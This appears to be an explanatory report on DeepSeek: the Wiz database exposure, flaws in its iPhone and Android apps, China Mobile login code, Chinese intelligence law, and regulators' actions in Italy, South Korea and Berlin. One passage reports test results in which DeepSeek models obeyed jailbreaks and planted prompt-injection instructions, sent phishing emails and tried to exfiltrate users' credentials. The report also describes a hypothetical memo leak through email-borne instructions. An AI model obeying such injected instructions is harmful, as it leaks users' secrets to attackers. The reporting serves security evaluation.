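# DeepSeek's data security failures and government bans: model safety or national security?

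## What DeepSeek offers and who can reach the data

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company from Hangzhou, China. It develops large language models, programs that answer text by predicting which words are likely to come next, and runs a chatbot built on them. The chatbot became popular in the West in January 2025. Within weeks, security researchers had reported flaws in how DeepSeek protected users' data, privacy regulators had opened inquiries, and governments had begun to bar the app from official devices. In October 2026, the United States published an order removing DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. The question of whether DeepSeek is "safe" covers three different concerns: how the model behaves, how well the company protects what users type, and whether the Chinese state can read it.

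In *Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich*, Stoyanovich (2025) told a US House subcommittee that the DeepSeek assistant launched on 10 January and soon reached the top of Apple's US App Store. On 20 January DeepSeek (2025) released R1, a model it described as on par with o1 from the US company OpenAI. By 25 January the app led the iPhone charts, according to NowSecure, which tests mobile app security.

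### Three ways to use the same model

People can use R1 without the app because DeepSeek published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, under a licence that lets anyone download and run them. DeepSeek has continued to release open models. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists one from October 2026 among the newest open releases.

People can use the same model in three ways. The first is DeepSeek's own service, which consists of the app, the website and a paid interface for programmers' own software. All three send what users type to DeepSeek's servers. The second is through another company that runs the open weights on its machines and sells access, and NowSecure names Microsoft as one that does. The third is self-hosting, where an organisation downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers. This takes some effort and suitable hardware.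 R1 does not run on a phone, as the technology site BGR pointed out in January 2025.

Users can't always tell whether a product sends their text to DeepSeek. An app from an unrelated developer may pass every prompt to DeepSeek's paid interface. DeepSeek (2026) excludes users of such apps from its current privacy policy and leaves it to the developer to tell them what happens to their data.

### One memo, three routes

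Suppose an official in a European ministry pastes a confidential memo into the model and asks for a summary.

If the official uses the DeepSeek app, the memo goes to servers in China, where DeepSeek can read it. Under the current policy, other companies in DeepSeek's corporate group may also process it for purposes that include storage, analytics and training new models, and outside contractors receive whatever they need for their work. DeepSeek keeps the text for as long as the official has an account, unless the official deletes the chat. Public authorities may get it on terms discussed below. Unauthorized people might also get access to it, since researchers found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet and weak encryption in the iPhone app. The official is also exposed to any flaws in the model itself.

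If the official uses an American cloud company that hosts the same weights, the memo goes to that company's data centre and not to DeepSeek. Who can read it then depends on the host's staff, contracts and defences, and on which country's law binds the host. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for instance, US authorities can require an American provider to hand over data it stores abroad. The ministry may well prefer this arrangement, but the memo has still left its own systems. The model is also the same. NowSecure recommended hosted versions as a way around the app's flaws, but warned that the censorship built into the model remains unless someone customises it.

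If the ministry hosts the model itself, the memo stays on the ministry's own computers, where only its administrators and anyone who breaks into its network could read it. DeepSeek never receives the memo, so no Chinese agency can make the company hand it over.

What remains is the model, and here the most useful evidence comes from tests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in October 2025. The testers ran downloaded weights on local machines, so DeepSeek's servers played no part in the results. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, summarises them:

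- The testers tried 17 well-known jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. DeepSeek's models went along with 94–100% of overtly malicious requests, against 5–12% for the American models in the comparison.
- They also set the models to work as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email, and planted hostile instructions in the material the agents read. DeepSeek's V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of those tests; OpenAI's GPT-5 never did. The sturdiest DeepSeek model tried to send out users' login details in 37% of cases, against an average of 4% for the American models.
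- DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones.

An American agency has a stake in how Chinese models compare with American ones, but private testers found much the same weakness. The security company WithSecure got hostile instructions past R1 in 77% of attempts and past OpenAI's o1-preview in 27%. The age of these figures is a better reason for caution, because they describe models from 2025 and DeepSeek has since moved on to its V4 series.

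The agent tests matter most for the memo. If the ministry let its self-hosted model read incoming mail and send replies, a stranger could hide an instruction in an email, and the model would send them the memo if it obeyed. Self-hosting keeps the memo from DeepSeek but does not prevent this kind of attack.

Downloading the model also carries some risk. Christakis reports that the security firm Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights, but did find versions modified by other people that could run arbitrary code as soon as they were loaded. A search for R1 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returned over 1,000 derivatives. A ministry that loaded an unsafe one would have a security problem that DeepSeek did not cause.

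### DeepSeek's privacy policy

That the service stores data in China is not something investigators had to uncover. BGR quoted the relevant sentence from DeepSeek's privacy policy in January 2025, and when DeepSeek (2025) revised the policy on 14 February it kept the wording: the company stored what it collected in "secure servers located in the People's Republic of China". The revision had a separate passage for European users that repeated the point. (Christakis writes that the version of 5 December 2024 was silent on where the data went. BGR's quotation predates the February revision, so either that is a mistake or DeepSeek changed the text in between.)

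The current version, dated 10 February 2026, says more bluntly that "we directly collect, process and store your Personal Data in People's Republic of China." That sentence no longer includes the word "secure". DeepSeek has also added training foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its products, to its list of what its sister companies may do with the data. The 2025 list mentioned only "research and development", although DeepSeek already told European users then that it trained its technology on what they typed.

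In both versions, DeepSeek reserves the right to share data with law enforcement and public authorities if it believes in good faith that it needs to. Such clauses are common. How much this one should worry a ministry depends on which authorities can request the data and whether the company could refuse.

### What Chinese law lets the state demand

Critics most often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn of such work. These organisations plainly include DeepSeek. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national knowledge centre on China, notes that a draft of the law listed companies, political parties and public bodies separately. The final text uses only the broad word "organisations",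 which Carlsson takes as a deliberate choice to leave no one out.

On the broad reading, Article 7 compels a company to hand over what the intelligence services want. Murray Scot Tanner, an American defence analyst, argued in Lawfare within weeks of the law's passage that its drafters were moving from "defense" to "offense". Earlier security laws had mostly obliged people to guard against foreign spying, he argued, while this one created duties to help China's own intelligence gathering. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) reads the wider set of Chinese security laws similarly, warning American firms in China that these laws give Beijing expanded legal grounds for accessing their data. If so, Beijing has at least as strong a legal basis for accessing a Chinese firm's data.

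Some of the support for the broad reading is weaker than it looks. *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, concluded that the law applies to all Chinese citizens and could reach the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups. It also stated that the firm had read an English translation literally and had not interpreted the law as a Chinese court would.

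Scholars who start from the Chinese legal system tend to read the intelligence law more narrowly. Jeremy Daum, writing for the site China Law Translate in 2024, doubted that the drafters of Article 7 meant to make people actively help gather information. The article has no enforcement mechanism, and the law provides penalties only for obstructing intelligence work. The phrase "in accordance with law" may also bring in other statutes that limit what the state can take, such as China's personal information law. Under Article 11, the services are to collect information about foreign-linked conduct that endangers China's security, a much narrower category than anything that might interest a spy. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University went further and argued that the law permits only defensive intelligence work.

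The draft of China's Data Security Law, which came after the intelligence law, required police and state security bodies to go through "strict approval procedures" to get data for an investigation. It also required the holders of the data to cooperate. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China’s Draft Data Security Law* describes the approval requirement as a possible step towards limiting the intelligence law. Under the draft, the state would have more procedures to follow, but DeepSeek would still have no right to refuse.

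The dispute over Article 7 has limited practical importance. Daum, who gives the narrow reading in most detail, adds that a Chinese company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services whatever the article means. Carlsson, who approaches the question from the other side, also concludes that refusal is difficult, because of the power of the party-state and long custom, and that the 2017 law changed little for people in China. The defence that Chinese officials offered for Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, does not work for DeepSeek. The Financial Times reported a vice-minister's assurance that Beijing asks Chinese companies to obey local law when they operate abroad, but DeepSeek's servers are in China, where Chinese law applies.

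It is reasonable, then, to assume that the Chinese state could get the memo from DeepSeek if it wanted it. But statutes and privacy policies don't show whether any agency has ever asked for a user's chats.

### Three kinds of problem, and two questions

The problems described so far fall into three categories. *Model safety* concerns whether the model behaves acceptably, for example by refusing harmful requests. *Data security* concerns whether the company protects the data it collects from unauthorized access. A *national security concern* here is the worry that a foreign state could obtain the data or use the product against another state.

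Public debate about Chinese technology tends to treat these concerns as one. *Beyond Huawei and TikTok* (Williams, 2020) found American concerns about those two companies "multidimensional" and hard to separate into discrete national security risks. A chatbot raises still more concerns because people confide in it. Stewart Baker, a former senior official at the US National Security Agency, told the Associated Press that DeepSeek raises every worry about TikTok and also collects far more sensitive information (Tau, 2025, *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile*).

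Two questions help to sort any particular finding:

1. Would the problem remain if another company hosted the same model?
2. Would it remain if the same careless company were based in an allied country?

The jailbreaks are a model safety problem because they work on the downloaded weights wherever those run. The open database is a data security failure. Users avoid it when someone else hosts the model, but it would be just as open if DeepSeek had its offices in Toronto. The Chinese state's power to demand user data from DeepSeek is a national security concern, because it disappears if someone else hosts the model or if DeepSeek is based outside China.

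Some problems concern both model safety and national security. DeepSeek's censorship is built into the model and remains when another company hosts it, but a developer in Toronto would have had little reason to train it in. If a database is left open, Chinese intelligence officers can read it without invoking Article 7. Bad data security can therefore produce the same outcome that national security officials fear, wherever the company is based.

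The first question also bears on how far a ban should reach. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the American order of October 2026 covers third-party products built with DeepSeek. Brand and Lambert read the order as restricting the models as well as the company. Storage in China is a good reason to keep a memo out of DeepSeek's app, but a government needs a different reason to ban a product that runs the weights on a server in Virginia.

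## What security researchers found in the database, the app and the login page

Three security companies inspected different parts of DeepSeek's service in early 2025. Wiz, a cloud security firm in New York, reported an open database on 29 January. Feroot, a Canadian company that looks for threats on websites, reported on 5 February that it had found suspicious code on the login page, and NowSecure published its test of the iPhone app a day later. All three sell security products, and each write-up includes an invitation to potential customers. This is a reason to be sceptical of the headlines and recommendations, but less so of the technical details, which other people could check and in some cases did.

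### The open database

Wiz started by mapping what DeepSeek had connected to the internet. It found about 30 subdomains, which are addresses such as chat.deepseek.com that can lead to separate machines. Most hosted ordinary things, such as the chatbot, a page showing whether the service was running, and documentation for programmers.

Computers accept connections through numbered ports, and websites normally use ports 80 and 443. The Wiz team tried others too and found ports 8123 and 9000 open on two subdomains. These led to a ClickHouse database, a type that companies often use to store and search logs. The team found it within minutes, and it had no password. ClickHouse comes with a web page for typing database commands, so the team opened that page in a browser and requested a list of tables.

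One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They included chats in plain text and secret keys, which programs use in place of passwords to get into other systems. The table also recorded the routine workings of DeepSeek's servers, so a million entries does not mean a million conversations. Wiz did not say how many users were affected. The prompts it looked at were in Chinese, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*, but there may have been some in other languages.

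Anyone who found the page had full control of the database. Depending on how DeepSeek had configured ClickHouse, an intruder might also have copied passwords and files from the server itself. This is an inference from how ClickHouse works, because Wiz didn't try it. Wiz says it ran no intrusive queries beyond enumeration (listing what is there), though the team must have looked at some entries, since it could describe them.

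Wiz had more trouble reporting the problem than finding it. According to Silicon UK, Wiz did not know whom to contact, so it wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. Nobody answered, but DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour. Other reports also describe a fast response. Wiz's technology chief, Ami Luttwak, said it took "less than an hour" in a Reuters story that Al Arabiya published as *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web* (2025), and CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet* gives the time as "within hours". DeepSeek did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

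It is not publicly known whether anyone else got in first. Luttwak thought so, calling the database "so simple to find we believe we're not the only ones who found it". His guess is reasonable, since criminals or spies could have run the same search, but he offered no evidence of another visitor. The date of the oldest entry doesn't show when the database became reachable. DeepSeek's own connection records might identify visitors, if the company kept them and no intruder deleted them. In *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025), the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classes the exposure as an incident and not merely a hazard. The classification rests on the view that exposing user data is itself a harm, so it does not mean that anyone stole the data.

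### The iPhone app

NowSecure ran the app on real iPhones and inspected its code and traffic. It warns in its executive summary that the flaws may expose "prompt data", intellectual property and strategic plans, but the evidence in the body of the report is narrower.

The best-known finding is that DeepSeek had switched off App Transport Security for its entire iPhone app. This Apple protection stops apps from sending data over unencrypted connections. Anyone between the phone and the server, such as whoever runs a café's Wi-Fi, can read and alter data sent over plain HTTP, which lacks the encryption of HTTPS. Switching off the protection allows unencrypted traffic but does not cause it, so how serious this is depends on what the app actually sent.

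NowSecure's report lists 28 addresses that the app uses. Only two, both at fengkongcloud.com, use unencrypted HTTP. The app contacts them when a user first opens it, to fetch settings and register the phone. One request exposed the phone's language, its operating system and an identifier that reappeared in later requests. The other contained a fuller profile of the device, part of which the app had encrypted before sending. The remaining 26 addresses use HTTPS, including those for logging in, sending a prompt and fetching old chats.

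If the ministry official had pasted the memo into the app over café Wi-Fi, an eavesdropper could have learned some details about the phone, including that it ran DeepSeek. NowSecure did not show that the eavesdropper could have read the memo.

Readers of the coverage could easily have thought that all of the app's data was exposed. Gizmodo's *Cybersecurity Experts Warn of DeepSeek Vulnerabilities as Governments Ban App* said that the app "transmits data unencrypted over the internet", in a sentence that did not specify which data. The University of Waterloo IT department's *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* went further, warning that the flaws expose "any data transmitted or stored" by the app.

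The device data still has some value to a spy. In an example NowSecure admits is contrived, two people ask the same question about nanoparticles. One looks like a student, while the other has the latest iPad and connects through FirstNet, the American network for public safety agencies, which makes that person a more promising target. NowSecure adds that Salt Typhoon, a China-based hacking group that broke into US internet providers in late 2024, would have been well placed to intercept such traffic, but it presents no evidence that the group did so.

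The app's own encryption was also flawed. A function that saves user details used Triple DES, or 3DES, which applies a 1970s cipher three times and which security specialists no longer consider safe. The developers had also written the key into the app, so anyone who takes a copy of the app apart can extract the key and use it to decrypt data that the function encrypted on other people's phones. The developers had also left out the initialization vector, a changing value that makes the same text look different each time a program encrypts it.

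To confirm the flaw, NowSecure watched the running app decrypt a user ID that the app had generated. NowSecure's founder, Andrew Hoog, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the app also encrypts selected parts of the responses from DeepSeek's servers, so the weakness may have affected more than the ID. The published test does not show that the app used 3DES to encrypt chats.

NowSecure also recovered a username, a password and encryption keys from the DeepSeek app's cache, a file on the phone. A common Apple programming tool saves server responses there unless developers turn this off. An attacker could recover the login details and keys "notably with physical access to an unlocked device". Someone holding the official's unlocked phone could probably read the chats in the app anyway, but the password may also work after the phone is returned, or on other accounts where the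 official used it.

The app sent device data over HTTPS to Volcengine, a cloud platform owned by ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok. KrebsOnSecurity reports that NowSecure could not tell whether DeepSeek was simply renting a cloud service or whether the two companies shared more than that. NowSecure traced one Volcengine address to a machine in the United States on the network of Level 3, an American carrier, but ByteDance staff in China may be able to read data on a server in America. South Korea's privacy regulator later examined transfers to a ByteDance company.

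Hoog told KrebsOnSecurity that the poor security might be "cultural, or mandated by China, or a witting choice". The weaknesses would be a national security concern if the Chinese state had ordered them, but a data security problem of the kind any young company might have if the developers were in a hurry. Testing the app can reveal a badly stored key, but not why someone stored it that way. KrebsOnSecurity asked DeepSeek and Apple for comment, but its article includes no reply from either.

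### The Android app

NowSecure's report covered only the iPhone app. Hoog told KrebsOnSecurity that an in-depth analysis of the Android app was unfinished, but that there was little reason to expect a very different design. BGR, citing the technology site Ars Technica, nevertheless reported that researchers had found the Android app "even less secure".

The University of Waterloo's IT department tested the Android app and confirmed that it also lacked transport security. SecurityScorecard, which sells security ratings and so has a commercial interest of its own, examined version 1.0.8. *A Deep Peek at DeepSeek* reports weak encryption, keys written into the code and ByteDance software that monitors how the app performs. The app also shut itself down when it detected the tools researchers use to study software, though the testers found a way around this. Such defences make an app harder to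 inspect, but also harder for competitors and criminals to copy or tamper with. SecurityScorecard found no malicious behaviour and nothing in the traffic that the privacy policy had not disclosed.

Parts of its report are less convincing. The code samples look like textbook illustrations rather than lines from DeepSeek's app (one sets the secret key to "hardcoded_key"), so readers can't use them to check the findings. The report also warns that the app sends data to domains "linked to Chinese state-owned entities", because the domains led to internet addresses registered to China Telecom and China Unicom. Both companies are network carriers, and an address registered to a carrier shows whose network the traffic used, not that the carrier read the data. NowSecure traced one of the same domains, apmplus.volces.com, to Level 3, an American telecom company, and nobody took that as evidence that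 DeepSeek was passing data to Level 3.

All these tests covered early versions of the app. Any update can fix a flaw or add a new one, so NowSecure recommends testing every version before use. A ministry choosing software at the end of 2026 would need a test of the current version.

### The login page and China Mobile

Feroot examined DeepSeek's website, not its apps. The login page loaded a heavily obfuscated script, meaning code deliberately made hard to read. Feroot deciphered it and found links to systems that China Mobile uses to verify people's identities. The script also appeared to collect detailed information about the visitor's device. Byron Tau of the Associated Press broke the story, which Fortune republished. His article, *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company* (Tau, 2025), notes that technology companies around the world collect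 such device information for security and advertising.

In 2019 the US Federal Communications Commission unanimously refused to let China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company, operate in the United States, citing "substantial" national security concerns about its links to the Chinese state. In 2021 the Biden administration limited Americans' investments in the company after the Pentagon tied it to the Chinese military.

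The Associated Press asked two academics, Serge Egelman at Berkeley and Joel Reardon at the University of Calgary, to check Feroot's work. Both confirmed that the code was there. Neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, but they could not rule out that it happened for other users. Reardon thought it likely for some users or login methods. DeepSeek and China Mobile did not answer the AP's requests for comment.

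The difference between "could send" and "sent" matters because a web page can contain code that most visitors never trigger. NowSecure's list of components in the iPhone app includes Google's sign-in software, but that doesn't mean every DeepSeek user's login passes through Google. China Mobile's code may do a similar job for customers in China who log in with their phone numbers. That would explain why it stayed inactive in North America, though none of the researchers established this. Registering from inside China with a China Mobile number and recording the traffic would test the explanation more directly. To find out whether the code is active for the official in Europe, someone would have to repeat the test there.

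Feroot's own publicity did not clearly separate code that could send data from code observed sending it. Its chief executive, Ivan Tsarynny, posted two articles on the company's site on the same day. *Feroot Security Uncovers DeepSeek’s Hidden Code Sending User Data to China* (Tsarynny, 2025) has "sending" in the headline but "capable of transmitting" in the text. *Feroot Research Uncovers DeepSeek’s Connection to Chinese State-Owned Telecom* (Tsarynny, 2025) acknowledges that Feroot did not detect a transfer during the North American logins. Silicon UK repeated the stronger version in its headline, *DeepSeek Sends Data To Blacklisted China Mobile*, though its text also describes only a capability. The article also relays a claim by ABC News that users' search queries may be visible to Chinese state systems, but Feroot's finding concerned logins and device details and offers no evidence about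 chats.

Tsarynny told Tau that it was "hard to believe that something like this was accidental". He is probably right, since a developer is unlikely to connect a login page to a telecom company's identity system by mistake. But a deliberate connection can have an ordinary commercial purpose.

A 2026 test involving another Chinese AI company, MiniMax, produced stronger evidence than Feroot had. The American security firm Dragos planted private web links and fake login details in nearly two million test requests to AI providers. Links in requests that went through MiniMax's cloud were repeatedly opened two or three days later. Weeks afterwards, one appeared in a chat channel on Feishu, ByteDance's workplace software, and was opened on devices in Beijing and Shanghai. According to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which retells a Reuters report, MiniMax said that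 its security system had opened links automatically to scan for threats, and that this had stopped. The company did not comment on the Feishu link.

Dragos could show that text had reached MiniMax and that people or machines had then used part of it, but not that the Chinese state was involved. People who use a Chinese model through an intermediary may also be at risk. Atlas Cloud, a US provider, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told users of several MiniMax models to treat any secrets they had submitted as compromised.

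### Leaks at other AI companies

Western companies have exposed chats too. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it.

More recent cases at DeepSeek and OpenAI are closer to a direct comparison, because both companies' shared chats appeared in search results. In July 2026 David Konitzny, a search specialist, found that Google was listing DeepSeek chats for which users had created public links with the "Share" button. DeepSeek had warned users that anyone with the link could read the text, but not that the pages might appear in search results. The Russian outlet Baza looked through hundreds of the chats and found work documents, accounting material and private messages. OpenAI had the same problem with ChatGPT in July 2025, and soon removed the feature that let search engines find shared chats,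 as Lazovsky writes in *Ваши переписки из DeepSeek могли попасть в открытый доступ*.

Nobody had broken into DeepSeek, and chats that users had not shared stayed private. The Russian report by Antipov (2026) was nevertheless headlined *Треть всех пострадавших живут в России* ("A third of all victims live in Russia"). According to the report itself, 31% of the links in Konitzny's sample were to chats in Russian, and Konitzny had called the sample small and unrepresentative.

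Other AI chatbot apps have similar flaws. *That AI you confide in may be an open book*, by the security company Oversecured, describes one with secret keys in its code. One of those keys gave access to the developer's billing systems, which is more serious than what NowSecure demonstrated with DeepSeek's key. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) found that the apps it tested connected to many third-party services, mostly to profile users for advertising, but all of them sent their data over HTTPS. By that standard, DeepSeek's use of trackers was ordinary, but registering phones over an unencrypted connection was unusually careless.

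## What privacy regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany established

Unlike outside researchers, privacy regulators can demand answers and documents from a company and order it to stop handling people's data. They also enforce the same rules against local companies, so there is less reason to suspect that their findings single out DeepSeek for being Chinese.

Regulators that use these powers don't always make anything public. Christakis counts investigations in 13 European jurisdictions. Ireland's regulator asked DeepSeek for information on 29 January 2025, but Christakis and Raj found no public information about what followed (*DeepSeek One Year Later*, 2026). The authorities in Italy, South Korea and Berlin published much more.

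### Italy's order

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, wrote to the two companies that run DeepSeek. Its press release, *IA* (2025), lists the questions. The authority asked what personal data the companies collected, where they got it, what they used it for and on what legal basis, and whether they kept it on servers in China. It also asked what information they used to train the model and, if they had gathered personal data from the web, how they informed the people concerned. The companies had 20 days to reply.

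DeepSeek replied to the Garante the next day. It said that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to its handling of personal data.

The Garante checked and found that the app had indeed gone from Apple's and Google's stores. The website still worked, though, and people who had already registered could log in. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU if they offer services to people inside it, so the Garante concluded that DeepSeek had to comply. Its order, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), lists these breaches:

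- DeepSeek's reply failed to clarify the main points, which breached its duty to cooperate (Article 31).
- The privacy policy was available only in English and left out required information (Articles 12 to 14).
- The policy did not give a legal basis for each use of personal data (Article 6). The gaps in it also made it harder for people to exercise their rights, such as getting their data deleted.
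- DeepSeek had not appointed a representative in the EU (Article 27).
- It stored the data in China, in violation of the GDPR's safeguards and particularly the rules on security (Article 32).

The order bars both companies from processing the personal data of people in Italy through the DeepSeek service. It rests on Article 58(2)(f), which allows a regulator to limit or ban processing, and it took effect as soon as the companies received it. The Garante called the limit "definitive" but also opened a fuller investigation and reserved the right to decide differently afterward. The order does not forbid Italians from using DeepSeek. It also does not cover the open weights, so a ministry in Rome could still run the model on its own servers.

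The Garante reached these conclusions in two days, from a privacy policy, one reply and a look at the website and the app stores. That was enough evidence for most of them, because facts such as whether a policy is available in Italian are easy to check. The security finding has less support. The Garante relied on the policy to establish that the data was in China, but did not explain why storage there was insecure. The order mentions neither China's intelligence law nor the open database, which Wiz had reported the day before.

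The Garante had already taken similar action against an American company, OpenAI, when it temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. Christakis and Raj list four complaints: OpenAI told people too little about how it used their data, had no valid legal basis for training on it, did not check users' ages properly, and ran a chatbot that produced inaccurate statements. The accuracy complaint concerned what the model wrote, and nothing in the DeepSeek order does, so the ChatGPT case came closer to being about the model's behaviour.

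OpenAI cooperated by improving its privacy notices and letting people opt out of having their data used for training, and the Garante lifted the block within weeks. The Garante still fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 over those early practices, and OpenAI appealed. DeepSeek denied that European law applied to it, which left much less to negotiate about.

DeepSeek has since fixed some of what the Garante complained about. Its policy now gives European users a table of legal bases, and the company appointed an EU representative in late May 2025. Christakis attributes that appointment to enforcement action in Greece. But the Italian order was still in force in January 2026.

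### South Korea's inquiry

DeepSeek launched in South Korea on 15 January 2025 without a local representative, so the country's Personal Information Protection Commission sent its questions by email. It soon found problems with the app's privacy policy and its sharing of data with other companies. According to Fortune (2025), the commission said DeepSeek had admitted to paying too little attention to Korean privacy law. The commission expected fixing these problems to take a long time and recommended a suspension in the meantime. DeepSeek agreed, and the app was removed from Korean app stores on 15 February.

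The suspension stopped only new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, though the commission's vice-chairman, Choi Jang-hyuk, urged them not to enter personal information, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. Several ministries had separately blocked DeepSeek on official computers.

On 24 April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent data about Korean users to four companies in China and the United States, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). DeepSeek had not asked for the users' consent or mentioned the transfers in its privacy policy.

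One of the four was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company linked to ByteDance. NowSecure had found that the iPhone app sent device data to ByteDance's cloud, and the commission found that Volcano had also received the text of users' prompts. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's service to fix security weaknesses and improve the app. The commission considered it unnecessary to send prompts for those purposes, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April. According to Asia Business Outlook, the commission called Volcano an affiliate of ByteDance but a separate legal entity, so the finding does not establish that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, read anyone's chats.

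An official in Seoul who pasted a memo into the app that winter may therefore have unknowingly given it to a second Chinese company. The commission looked at Korean users, and its findings don't establish whether DeepSeek treated European prompts the same way. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports 1.5 million users in South Korea, but the number whose prompts reached Volcano may be different.

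The inquiry also clarified a passage in DeepSeek's privacy policy that had alarmed people by claiming the right to collect the patterns and rhythms of users' typing. DeepSeek told the commission that it had written the passage before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data, and it removed the passage. This is the company's own account, but the commission had the power to check it.

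DeepSeek made other changes while the inquiry was under way. GRC Report's *PIPC Calls for Changes to DeepSeek’s Privacy Practices* (2025) describes several of them:

- From 17 March, users could refuse to have what they typed used for training.
- On 28 March, DeepSeek submitted a Korean privacy policy containing the information the law requires.
- It introduced age checks. Before then it had claimed not to collect data from children under 14 but had no means of telling who they were.

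The commission told DeepSeek to destroy the prompts it had sent to Volcano, establish a proper legal basis for its transfers abroad and appoint a domestic agent. DeepSeek had 10 days to accept. If it accepted, the recommendations would have the force of an official order, and the company would then have 60 days to report on its progress.

Downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after they stopped. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek had accepted the recommendations by then, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. The event on that date was a competition for good examples of public administration, so the commission was probably presenting its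 work rather than issuing a new ruling.

The Korean case was about consent and disclosure. Nam Seok, the official who presented the results, said that ChatGPT and other AI services also send data abroad, but that DeepSeek had failed to tell its users or get their permission. PIPC (2025), a press release from the commission, describes penalties it imposed on much better-known companies under the same rules a week after DeepSeek's Korean launch. Kakao Pay, a Korean payment company, had to pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) for sending data on around 40 million users to the payment company Alipay without proper consent. Apple had to pay 2.4 billion won for not telling users about Alipay's role.

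None of the reported findings concerned the model's output or showed that a Chinese agency had seen the prompts. The commission's chairman, Ko Hak-soo, told reporters that companies' use of open-source models was "something to be encouraged", provided the authorities watched for security problems. Asia Business Daily gives DeepSeek's model as an example of such a model.

### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

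Several German data protection authorities began a coordinated investigation of DeepSeek in February 2025, and Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, took the lead in acting on it. On 6 May she asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025).

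A company may send personal data out of the EU if the European Commission has formally decided that the destination protects data adequately. The Commission has made no such decision for China, so a company sending data there needs "appropriate safeguards", such as contracts that bind the recipient, and the data must remain about as well protected as in the EU. Kamp found that DeepSeek had given no convincing evidence that its users' data was protected to that standard. She said that Chinese authorities have extensive rights to access data held by Chinese companies, and that users have no effective way to enforce their own rights in China. The transfers therefore breached Article 46(1) of the GDPR.

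Of the three cases, the risk of Chinese state access mattered most in the German one. If DeepSeek were based in Canada, the objection would largely disappear, because the EU has an adequacy decision for commercial organisations there. Kamp did not report that any Chinese agency had obtained a German user's chats. She did not need to, because the law required DeepSeek to show that the data was safe from such access, and she found that it had failed to do so.

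Christakis thinks Berlin's regulator relied on the wrong article of the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, defines a transfer as one organisation passing data to another organisation outside the EU. Someone in Berlin who types into DeepSeek's app gives the data directly to a company in China, without any organisation in Europe passing it on. The board's guidelines give a similar case as an example of something that is not a transfer.

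Christakis seems to be right that collecting data directly from users is not a transfer. But the Berlin press release also mentions Chinese "data processors", firms that handle data on DeepSeek's behalf, and passing data on to them might qualify as a transfer. The release doesn't separate the two steps. DeepSeek would gain little from winning the argument anyway, because the GDPR's rules on security, transparency and legal basis also apply to direct collection. Christakis and Raj consider the Garante's reliance on the security article more precise.

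Breaches of the GDPR normally lead to fines, as heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* points out. Kamp decided against a fine because Berlin could not have collected it in China, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. Instead, on 27 June, Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 16 lets anyone report illegal material to a platform, which must review the report but makes its own decision.

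Both companies declined to remove the app. Euractiv's *Google keeps DeepSeek on German app store, spiting data protectors* (2025) reported that it was still in both German stores in August, and Christakis and Raj found it there in January 2026. They also see a danger in Berlin's approach, because it asks two companies to judge a complicated question of privacy law. If regulators in different countries send conflicting notices, an app could be legal in one part of the EU's single market and blocked in another.

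### Why the Korean suspension ended

The Korean commission told DeepSeek what it had to fix under the suspension and let the company decide when to return once it complied with Korean law. Italy's order bars all processing of data from people in Italy and doesn't list any steps that would lift the ban.

Christakis and Raj attribute much of the difference to leverage. The Korean commission had a record of harsh penalties. In the Kakao Pay case, it also ordered Alipay to destroy a model built on data obtained without consent, which an AI company might fear more than a fine. DeepSeek had less to lose in Europe, where it could not be sure of satisfying every regulator and had told the Garante that it wasn't in the Italian market. They also allow for a charitable explanation, that a small company facing many regulators at once dealt first with the ones it could satisfy.

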